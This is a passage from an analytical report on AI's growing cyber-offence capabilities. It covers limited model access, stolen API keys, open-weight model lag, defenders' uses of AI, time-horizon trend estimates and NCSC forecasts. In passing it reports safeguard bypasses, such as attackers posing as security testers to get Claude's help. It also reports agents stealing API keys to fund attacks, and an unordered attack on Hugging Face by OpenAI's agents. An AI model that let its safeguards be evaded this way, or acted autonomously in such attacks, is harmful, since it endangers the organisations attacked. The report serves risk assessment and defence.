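Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that this kind of limited access is meant to let defenders use advanced cyber abilities before attackers do. His examples were Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which help trusted security specialists find and fix flaws. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include both companies.

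OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited who could use its strongest cyber features. AISI didn't test the public version on Zero Energy, so we don't know how far it would get there or how hard its refusals would be for an attacker to bypass.

Safeguards sometimes fail. The group behind the GTG-1002 spying campaign got Claude to work for them by posing as legitimate security testers. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a more consequential case from June 2026, when someone reportedly bypassed the guardrails on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and gained access to their ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both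 models off for everybody.

Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter guardrails. In the meantime, security teams in allied countries had lost the models along with everyone else. Restricting a model gives an advantage only to defenders allowed to use it, and *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a government can cut off foreign defenders as easily as foreign attackers.

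### Stolen accounts

Attackers can also use a model at someone else's expense. Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, a kind of password that identifies the account to charge. Investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant say criminals steal these keys from companies' cloud accounts and resell the access (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). One resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google thinks Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys.

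One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the company that owned the keys faced nearly $1 million in charges. The Cairn hacker used about $5,000 worth of tokens to attack 1,200 websites, so $1 million would pay for about 200 campaigns of that size.

Thieves find exposed keys quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy computers holding fake cloud credentials that raised an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days, one operator stole 53 sets of credentials and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it.

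AI agents can steal API keys themselves. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon observed attackers using ARTEX, the hacking kit in the FBI's alert, to collect keys from badly protected AI applications between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The agents checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool, which gave them access to the AI they used to look for more keys. Amazon learned this because the agents sent their working notes to its decoys. The notes listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

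Stolen keys make cost a much smaller obstacle to using good models, but they do less to get around safeguards. A thief normally gets the same model as the key's owner, with the same refusals, though a ban matters less if he can switch to another stolen key. The danger would be greater if he stole the account of a security firm with access to a restricted model. None of these reports describes such a theft, but each organisation that a developer adds to its trusted list gives thieves another account to target.

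This kind of access is also unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the charges and cancelled their keys. An attacker who needs an agent to work inside Tarnbrook's network for two days could lose access to the model halfway through.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Attackers can run an open-weight model privately and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back. ARTEX, a program for running agents rather than a model, shows how little a withdrawal achieves once people have copies. Its creator removed it from the software-sharing site GitHub in October. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the FBI warned in November that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still spreading. According to the FBI, attackers using ARTEX preferred DeepSeek's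 Flash models because they were cheap and fairly capable, and had no noticeable guardrails when the attacker described the work as a security test.

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It tested two leading open-weight models on its cyber ranges and on 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each open model, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

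| Open-weight model and test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

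AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The last row doesn't fit this summary well. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then, so DeepSeek's lag on that cyber range was probably longer than seven months. The 4 to 7 month estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

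AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made little effort to get their best performance. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the estimate mostly reflects tasks that the best closed models had been able to handle for some time.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July, fits the estimate on some tests. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found something similar on CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to complete some scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could complete some by the time Irregular tested it. Irregular still thought the best closed models were clearly more reliable over long operations.

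The results on browser exploits are very different. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 in UK AISI and CAISI's test, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had already completed 18. No open-weight model in these tests had reached that level, so we can't calculate the lag in months. We know only that it was more than three months in July and would keep growing until an open-weight model caught up.

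AISI measures the lag by finding the past closed model that today's open model resembles. But attackers and defenders want to know how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed one, and the two periods are the same only if progress is steady. If closed models make a large jump, the measured lag can stay at four months while the wait ahead becomes much longer.

### Open models after September 2026

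Suppose a closed model first reached some new hacking ability in September 2026, the month OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The table shows when open-weight models would follow if each published lag held. The last lag comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used external data on AI abilities in general.

| Lag | What it describes | Open-weight models follow in |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 months | Hacking, leading open models in mid-2026 | January–April 2027 |
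| 6–10 months | Hacking, open models from most of 2025 | March–July 2027 |
| 4–8 months | AI abilities in general | January–May 2027 |

All these dates assume that open-weight developers will reproduce the new ability about as quickly as they reproduced earlier ones. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether those developers will match the jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

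We can partly test the assumed lag of 4 to 7 months on Mythos Preview. Counting from April, an open-weight model should have matched its browser exploits between August and November 2026. If none has done so by early December, the lag on this kind of work is already almost eight months, and January 2027 is probably too early to expect open-weight models to match the abilities of the Astra models. One open-weight model that completed a similar number of exploits would restore confidence in the shorter lag.

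The difference in ability could also grow even if the lag stays constant. After Zero Energy, AISI said it saw no evidence that the acceleration in AI's cyber abilities would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If closed models keep improving at an increasing rate, open models that stay six months behind will trail them by more in ability each year, even though open models are also getting more dangerous.

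One way open developers catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole warned that distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than the leading American models, but this is unproven. If distillation is important, keeping a model from the public may delay open developers as well as would-be misusers, because those developers couldn't train on its answers. The lag for a restricted model could then be longer than the lag AISI measured, which was mostly against models anyone could pay to use.

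When open models catch up, they may also be much cheaper. At the prices AISI used, an attempt at The Last Ones that costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so running it repeatedly would be a poor way to attack Tarnbrook, but it could be worthwhile against thousands of companies with weaker networks.

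### What defenders can find with the same models

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a copy of its research platform. The copy ran in Amazon's cloud, with the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to reach other people's files or steal credentials.

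AISI's teams had a model read the source code, an agent explore the running system, and a security researcher work with a model and approve its every action. The agent and the researcher both found the same serious mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could exploit it in five steps to read other people's data, without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

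Those prices leave out staff time, which was probably the larger expense. Reading the source code took the least human work to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws. But many of the flaws were less serious than the model rated them or impossible to exploit. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered, so this method ended up needing the most human work.

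The exercise is also evidence about attackers. Models moved through a real organisation's cloud setup and accessed data they weren't supposed to see, whereas Zero Energy had no cloud services. A basic commercial alert system didn't detect any of this. AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged some of the activity, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials. This suggests that good monitoring can still catch at least some agents, though AISI didn't test whether anyone would have responded in time.

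AISI searched its own systems and found its mistake before an attacker did. It also worked with the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre on a similar exercise. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. Unlike most flaws that AI finds, this one was an immediate danger, so finding it probably prevented harm.

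AI also helps defenders after a break-in. Dan Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, wrote that Hugging Face's team asked closed models to help analyse the malicious code from OpenAI's agents, but the models refused because of safeguards meant to stop attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that an attacker could also have used, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of days.

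### Fixing takes longer than finding

Even after a flaw was found at Tarnbrook, someone would have to write a fix, check that it didn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. The American agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which should be among the first that any company fixes. According to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited by Jones, whose employer sells software for managing updates, organisations patched only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The report also found that exploited flaws were behind 31% of breaches, making them a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time in its 19 years.

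A 46% increase in the number of flaws would have been enough to cause the drop from 38% to 26%, even if companies had fixed as many flaws as the year before. The drop therefore doesn't prove that companies got slower, but they did fall further behind. The rise in disclosures from AI-assisted searches could make this worse.

The time between an update's release and its installation matters more as attackers get faster. Suppose Tarnbrook takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers need ten days to work out an exploit from it. Tarnbrook is then vulnerable to that exploit for 20 days. If an agent can write the exploit in four hours, Tarnbrook is vulnerable for almost 30 days. Later models can add at most the remaining four hours, so from then on the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly Tarnbrook installs updates, at least for flaws that already have a fix.

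Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", Infosecurity Magazine reports. This is good advice but very demanding, because a company that installs every update within hours has little time to test it, and a faulty update can stop a factory just as an attack can. Tarnbrook might reasonably accept that risk for its website but not for the computers that run its production line.

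Some systems can't be patched at all, because the maker has gone out of business or no longer supports the product. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. Leaving them online is risky. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the kit in the FBI's alert is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services.

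Meserole suggested that AI agents could help by rewriting old software in safer programming languages. This could work for a company that has the source code and can test the result, but it would not help a waterworks with a twenty-year-old pump controller whose code belongs to someone else.

### Attackers first, defenders later?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their software for flaws before releasing it, and they have the source code and network plans, which attackers usually lack. One fix can protect everyone who installs it, while attackers who relied on the flaw have to find another. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and AI can find most of them, attackers should eventually run short of flaws to exploit. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation for security saved more than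 $2 million per breach on average. But those organisations probably already had more money and better security teams, so AI may account for only part of the savings.

This argument is weakest in assuming that flaws will run out. Companies write new software all the time, and people with little training now use AI to write some of it. Woodward and Rogoyski, who wrote the article, warn that such code is already getting into business systems. AI could add flaws about as fast as it removes them.

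Attackers can move faster than defenders. They can use an exploit as soon as it works, and false leads cost them little. The Cairn hacker's agents failed at about 1,100 websites, but each failure cost only about $4. When a defender's model reports flaws that don't exist, experienced engineers have to spend time reading the reports. AI also makes some victims worth attacking for the first time. Small water companies and local governments often have weak defences, and Meserole thinks they have escaped some attacks only because skilled attackers didn't find them worth the effort.

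Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the organisation. The scholar Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs an organisation to build and manage its abilities, which varies between organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite her work, conclude that well-funded defenders may gain from AI while poorly funded ones with old systems fall further behind. This fits the evidence better than a general advantage for either side. AISI found and fixed a serious mistake within a two-week project, while organisations in Verizon's data left about three-quarters of the most urgent flaws unpatched.

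Whether defenders come out ahead in the long run depends partly on whether software runs out of flaws to find. Researchers could test this by taking a large program whose developers have fixed everything one model found, then searching it again with a much stronger model. If the second search found few serious flaws, defenders' long-term prospects would look much better. If it found as many as the first, attackers and defenders would have to race to find new flaws each time a stronger model came out.

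To tell whether attackers or defenders are ahead, we would need figures on how long organisations take to install fixes and how long attackers take to exploit the same flaws, with large and small organisations counted separately. The PHP flaws that AI helped find in October 2026 would be a good place to start. The developers have released fixes, so the remaining risk depends on how many servers still lack them when an open-weight model can write the exploit.

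## How fast is AI's cyber capability growing, and how far can the trend be extended?

How long defenders have before that happens depends on how fast models improve. Evaluators usually measure this speed by how long the cyber time horizon takes to double. From today's horizon and its doubling time, we can calculate when a model should be able to complete hacking tasks that take an expert a week. Dates calculated this way have not proved very accurate.

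### From a list of tasks to a time horizon

AISI computes the horizon from its short, self-contained hacking tasks. It left out its cyber ranges because it had only two at the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. Give every task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
2. Run a model on all the tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens for each, and record how often it succeeds.
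3. Fit a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which it crosses 80%. That length is the model's 80% time horizon.
4. Do the same for other models, then fit an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date.

AISI took the approach from METR, the research group that examined the attack on Hugging Face. METR developed it for software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original curve as

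log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log2(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task with a human time of *t*. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and a higher *b* means *p* falls faster as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, 2^((*a* − log 4) / *b*), where log is the natural logarithm.

The curve is easier to follow in terms of odds. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so its odds of completing a 16-minute task were 4 to 1. Suppose the odds halve each time the task length doubles (this slope is invented, and corresponds to a *b* of about 0.69). The odds would then be 2 to 1 at 32 minutes and 1 to 1 at 64 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon would be 64 minutes.

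If the horizon grows from *H1* to *H2* in *m* months, its doubling time is *m* / log2(*H2* / *H1*). For example, growth from 4 minutes to 16 minutes in ten months is two doublings, so the doubling time is five months. With more than two models, the evaluators fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

### Eight months, then 4.7

In December 2025, AISI reported that the 50% horizon had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this doubling time an "estimated upper bound", so progress could have been faster. The estimate dated from November, and AISI later said the estimate for the 80% horizon was the same.

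By February 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on a single release. But the two estimates seem to cover different periods. AISI's chart for the first starts in early 2023, while the second starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out the slower early years may therefore explain part of the drop from 8 to 4.7 months.

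Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than either trend implied. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

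| Series | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI reads them | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview |
| Peters, July 2025 | Previous five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
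| Lyptus Research, 2026 | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The estimates that start in 2024 all fall between four and six months. Their agreement suggests that the growth isn't peculiar to AISI's tasks, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because all three groups used METR's method on many of the same models. A flaw in the method would affect all of their estimates.

The studies agree much less about the horizons themselves. In mid-2025, AISI put the best 50% horizon at over an hour, while Peters put it at six minutes. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that he had given each model only one attempt per task, couldn't afford to test some models and had relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times. Lyptus Research found a horizon of about three hours for the best models of early 2026. Comparing Peters's six minutes with those three hours would give a doubling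 time of less than two months, but much of that apparent growth would come from the change of method.

### Extending the line to a 40-hour task

Suppose we want to know when a model will have an 80% horizon of 40 hours, a working week for an expert. Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes in September 2025. Forty hours is 150 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 7.2 times (log2(150) ≈ 7.2).

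| Assumed doubling time | Time needed | Date of a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 58 months | Mid-2030 |
| 5.0 months | 36 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 4.7 months | 34 months | Mid-2028 |
| 4.1 months | 30 months | Early 2028 |

The projected date depends less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If Sonnet 4.5's horizon had been 32 minutes, the task would be one doubling closer, and the date would be only 4.7 months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out, so the trend line probably should start somewhat higher. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by seven, because the task is seven doublings away. In the three months between AISI's two estimates, the projected date moved two years closer.

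### Six tasks that stopped being hard

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. On the 4.7-month trend, the horizon would have been about 40 minutes by then. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the same token limit. With the invented slope used above, a model with a 40-minute horizon would solve an eight-hour task a quarter of the time. Its chance of solving all six would be about 1 in 4,000, so luck is a very poor explanation.

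If we treat eight hours as Mythos Preview's horizon, the horizon had doubled 4.9 times since Sonnet 4.5. At the trend's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that should have taken until late summer 2027. A 40-hour horizon is only 2.3 doublings away from eight hours. At the same rate, it would arrive in about March 2027 instead of mid-2028, so including this one model makes the projected date 16 months earlier.

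But eight hours isn't a real measurement of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which could be somewhat lower or far higher. A model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would still have a one in twenty chance of solving all six. To measure the horizon, AISI would need tasks long enough for the model to fail some of them, and the longest in the suite takes 12 hours. The upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore very large. Without the token limit, AISI found success rates so high that it can't calculate a horizon at all.

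The method stopped working when its results mattered most. We can't tell from this suite whether a model may already have a 40-hour horizon or whether the first might come in 2028.

Extending the curve past the longest task doesn't help much, because the answer depends on which curve we choose. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on mathematical puzzles, describes METR's curve as a convenient form rather than an account of how a model's reasoning gets worse on harder problems. It also fits a curve in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human would need, as it would if every extra minute carried the same risk of failure. Both curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of similar size. The calculation for a 32-step attack also assumed a fixed risk of failure at every step.

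Far beyond the horizon, however, the two curves come apart. This is what each would imply for a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, keeping the invented slope for the first:

| Human time for the task | Success if the odds halve with each doubling | Success if every minute carries the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 67% | 64% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

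Only longer tasks can settle the matter, and having experts attempt them takes a lot of time. METR typically has about four people attempt each of its tasks. Twenty 40-hour tasks with four attempts each would take up to 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one expert. Several experts could finish sooner by sharing the work, but the new tasks might still become too easy for models within months.

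### Errors in the human times

The scale is also uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of its 228 software tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For the rest, it averaged the times of successful attempts only, so a task that two people finish in two hours and two others fail still counts as a two-hour task. AISI relied on estimates for a larger share of its hacking tasks, and timed only a few people on the six longest.

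If every estimate of human time were twice the true value, correcting them would halve all the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length do change it. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from 15 minutes to eight hours in 20 months, which is five doublings, or one every four months. If the estimates for the 15-minute tasks were correct but the eight-hour tasks really took four hours, there were only four doublings, or one every five months. AISI revised its estimate for The Last Ones from 14 hours to 20, a change of about half a doubling for a single attack.

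Even if task times were measured perfectly, a longer task may not be much harder. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. AI therefore had to improve much less to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

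If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes lies in the middle of it. Some of the earlier growth would then have been easier than it looked, and models would have had to improve more to reach eight hours than the number of doublings suggests. Nobody seems to have checked this for hacking. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's data.

### A low budget and no defenders

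AISI set the limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. The Decoder reported that in Lyptus Research's tests, five times as many tokens raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

The token limit may also distort the trend. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with Irregular, reports that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. A low limit therefore holds back the newest models most, which makes growth look slower than it is for an attacker who can pay for more tokens. In those tests, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and an attempt with the larger budget cost only about $10 on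 average.

The lack of defenders has the opposite effect, since it makes a long horizon look more dangerous than it may be. A model could repeatedly double its horizon by persisting longer at a task, yet gain little against a company that responds to alarms within an hour.

### The test that was supposed to last

AISI also built harder tests to try to stay ahead of the models. According to Engadget, it predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete one of them, Zero Energy, but both Astra models did. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

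GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the prediction was wrong by at least three months, and probably by more if AISI had expected the range to last well beyond the end of the year. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them.

Models beat AISI's eight-month trend, then its 4.7-month trend, then its prediction about Zero Energy. If AISI's errors were random, it should have overestimated models about as often as it underestimated them, so these misses are a reason to suspect that it has been adjusting too cautiously. The misses aren't independent, though, because Mythos Preview alone beat both trends. The badly configured router also made the range easier, which partly explains the last miss.

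AISI said in December that it saw no sign of a slowdown (quoted in The Jakarta Post). This is weaker evidence for continued acceleration than it sounds, because once models solve nearly every task in a test suite, their scores wouldn't show a slowdown.

Tests with room left at the top are more informative. Irregular's FrontierCyber asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, with GPT-6 Astra:

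| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra scored between two and four and a half times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the first three levels, a very large gain for models released about two months apart. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the benchmark can still measure further improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. These results are a reason for caution about difficulty scales, including time horizons, which assume that models find tasks harder in roughly the same order as people do.

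### Which dates a trend can give

A trend is most useful for predicting one or two doublings ahead, on the kind of task it was measured on. In February 2026, a reasonable forecast was that the horizon on AISI's tasks would probably double by the summer, and even that would have been too cautious.

We can also use the trend to estimate how quickly old evidence goes out of date. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year; if it doubles every eight months, it grows nearly threefold. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which makes sense at either rate.

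The trend isn't enough to predict when AI could successfully attack Tarnbrook, let alone carry out a transformative attack. AISI said its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities will work against defended real-world systems. A model with a 40-hour time horizon might still be unable to stay hidden from a security team or work out which valve to close.

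To forecast those abilities from a trend, researchers would have to measure them in several generations of models under the same conditions. No one has yet published a result for the strongest models facing defenders who respond, so there is no trend to extend. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its evaluations. The first result from such a test would show how well the best models perform against those defences, but researchers would have to test later models the same way before they could estimate a doubling time.

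## When do forecasters expect transformative attacks, and how good is their record?

Without such a trend, forecasts of transformative attacks depend mostly on judgement. The best way to check that judgement is to look at the three assessments Britain's NCSC has published on how AI will affect cyberattacks. Enough time has passed to grade much of the first two.

### What the NCSC means by "unlikely"

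The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked ahead to 2025. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, in November 2026. The agency takes its probability words from a scale that British intelligence analysts share:

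| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Events the NCSC calls "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't show that the agency judged badly.

Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% probability scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

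### How the first two assessments have held up

Public evidence up to early December 2026 supports these grades. The NCSC also sees classified intelligence, which might change some of them.

| Judgement | NCSC's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| *January 2024, to 2025* | | |
| Attackers put AI to its more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Right: the first well-documented campaign run largely by AI came in September 2025 |
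| Less-skilled attackers gain a lot in simple operations such as spear phishing | Almost certain | Probably right: AI's emails matched human experts' in a small 2024 trial |
| The most capable states gain only minimally in lateral movement | No probability given | Too low: Claude moved between systems for the GTG-1002 spies in 2025 |
| Less-skilled attackers gain nothing in lateral movement | No probability given | Roughly right: agents that could do it for them became good only around the end of the period |
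| *May 2025, to 2027* | | |
| AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws, so such attacks increase | Almost certain | Probably right already, though nobody knows how much of the 2026 increase is due to AI |
| AI improves existing methods and doesn't create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Right so far |
| AI hacking tools reach a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Right: ARTEX is one example |
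| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Right so far |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are developed | Unlikely | Wrong about what AI can do, undecided about what attackers do with it |

The last judgement is the most relevant to transformative attacks. In May 2025, the NCSC added that skilled people would need to "remain in the loop". Whether the NCSC was wrong depends on what counts as developing such an attack.

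If a successful test is enough, it has happened. By October 2026 Claude Opus 5 was taking over Booz Allen's simulated company from outside in every attempt, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through Zero Energy. If the attack has to be on a real organisation, the best example is the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered. The other candidates are weaker, because nobody has shown that exploit_agent's attacks worked, and experts dispute how much of the work people did in the attack on Taiwan. If the attack has to be deliberate and against a well-protected organisation, no public case qualifies, and the NCSC could still be right at the end of 2027.

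Even a clear miss would be weak evidence about the agency's calibration. It used "unlikely" for two of the judgements in the table, and the other one was right. If two independent events each have a 30% chance, at least one of them will happen about half the time (1 − 0.7² = 51%).

The direction of the errors is more of a concern, because the NCSC and AISI both underestimated AI progress. The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help states move through networks, and it expected AI to take longer to be able to run a whole attack. These errors probably all arose because agents got better at long tasks faster than expected, so they are weaker evidence that forecasters habitually underestimate AI than unrelated errors would be.

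A high proportion of correct forecasts wouldn't be very reassuring either. Many of the NCSC's "almost certain" judgements were about trends already under way in 2025, such as criminals using AI for phishing and malware. If a forecaster gave nine events a 97.5% chance and a tenth a 30% chance, and all ten happened, the average Brier score would be about 0.05. That looks excellent (0 is perfect), even if the tenth event was the only one that mattered.

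Both assessments did warn that events might overtake them. The first assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" (AI that changes society as a whole, which isn't the same as a transformative attack). That assumption makes its forecast harder to grade, because someone could blame any miss on a breakthrough. The second warned that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55–75% chance on the NCSC's scale.

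### Ransomware against hospitals and power stations

The NCSC's latest public warning gives a later date and a higher probability. Its annual report, launched on 3 November 2026, called it "highly likely" that criminals seeking money would use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. "Highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, gives the timing as "within two years".

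This forecast could come true without a transformative attack. Ransomware that locked one hospital's appointment system would count, as would ransomware that shut down a power station. How bold the forecast is also depends on what counts as AI-powered. If AI only has to help write the code, the forecast is very safe and may already have come true unnoticed, since two-thirds of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude to write malware. If the malware has to use a model to make decisions while it runs, 80–90% is much bolder.

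The NCSC mainly expects more attacks of familiar kinds, which is the scale sense of "transformative". In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years and that attackers can now find and exploit in far greater numbers. He said it had not arisen "because AI has invented new ways to attack us". In June he had said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, forecasts faster and more numerous attacks by people with the same goals as before.

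The agency's record gives some reason to trust this forecast. It has been good at predicting that existing trends would continue, though worse at predicting when AI would acquire new abilities, and the warning about hospitals and power stations doesn't depend on new abilities.

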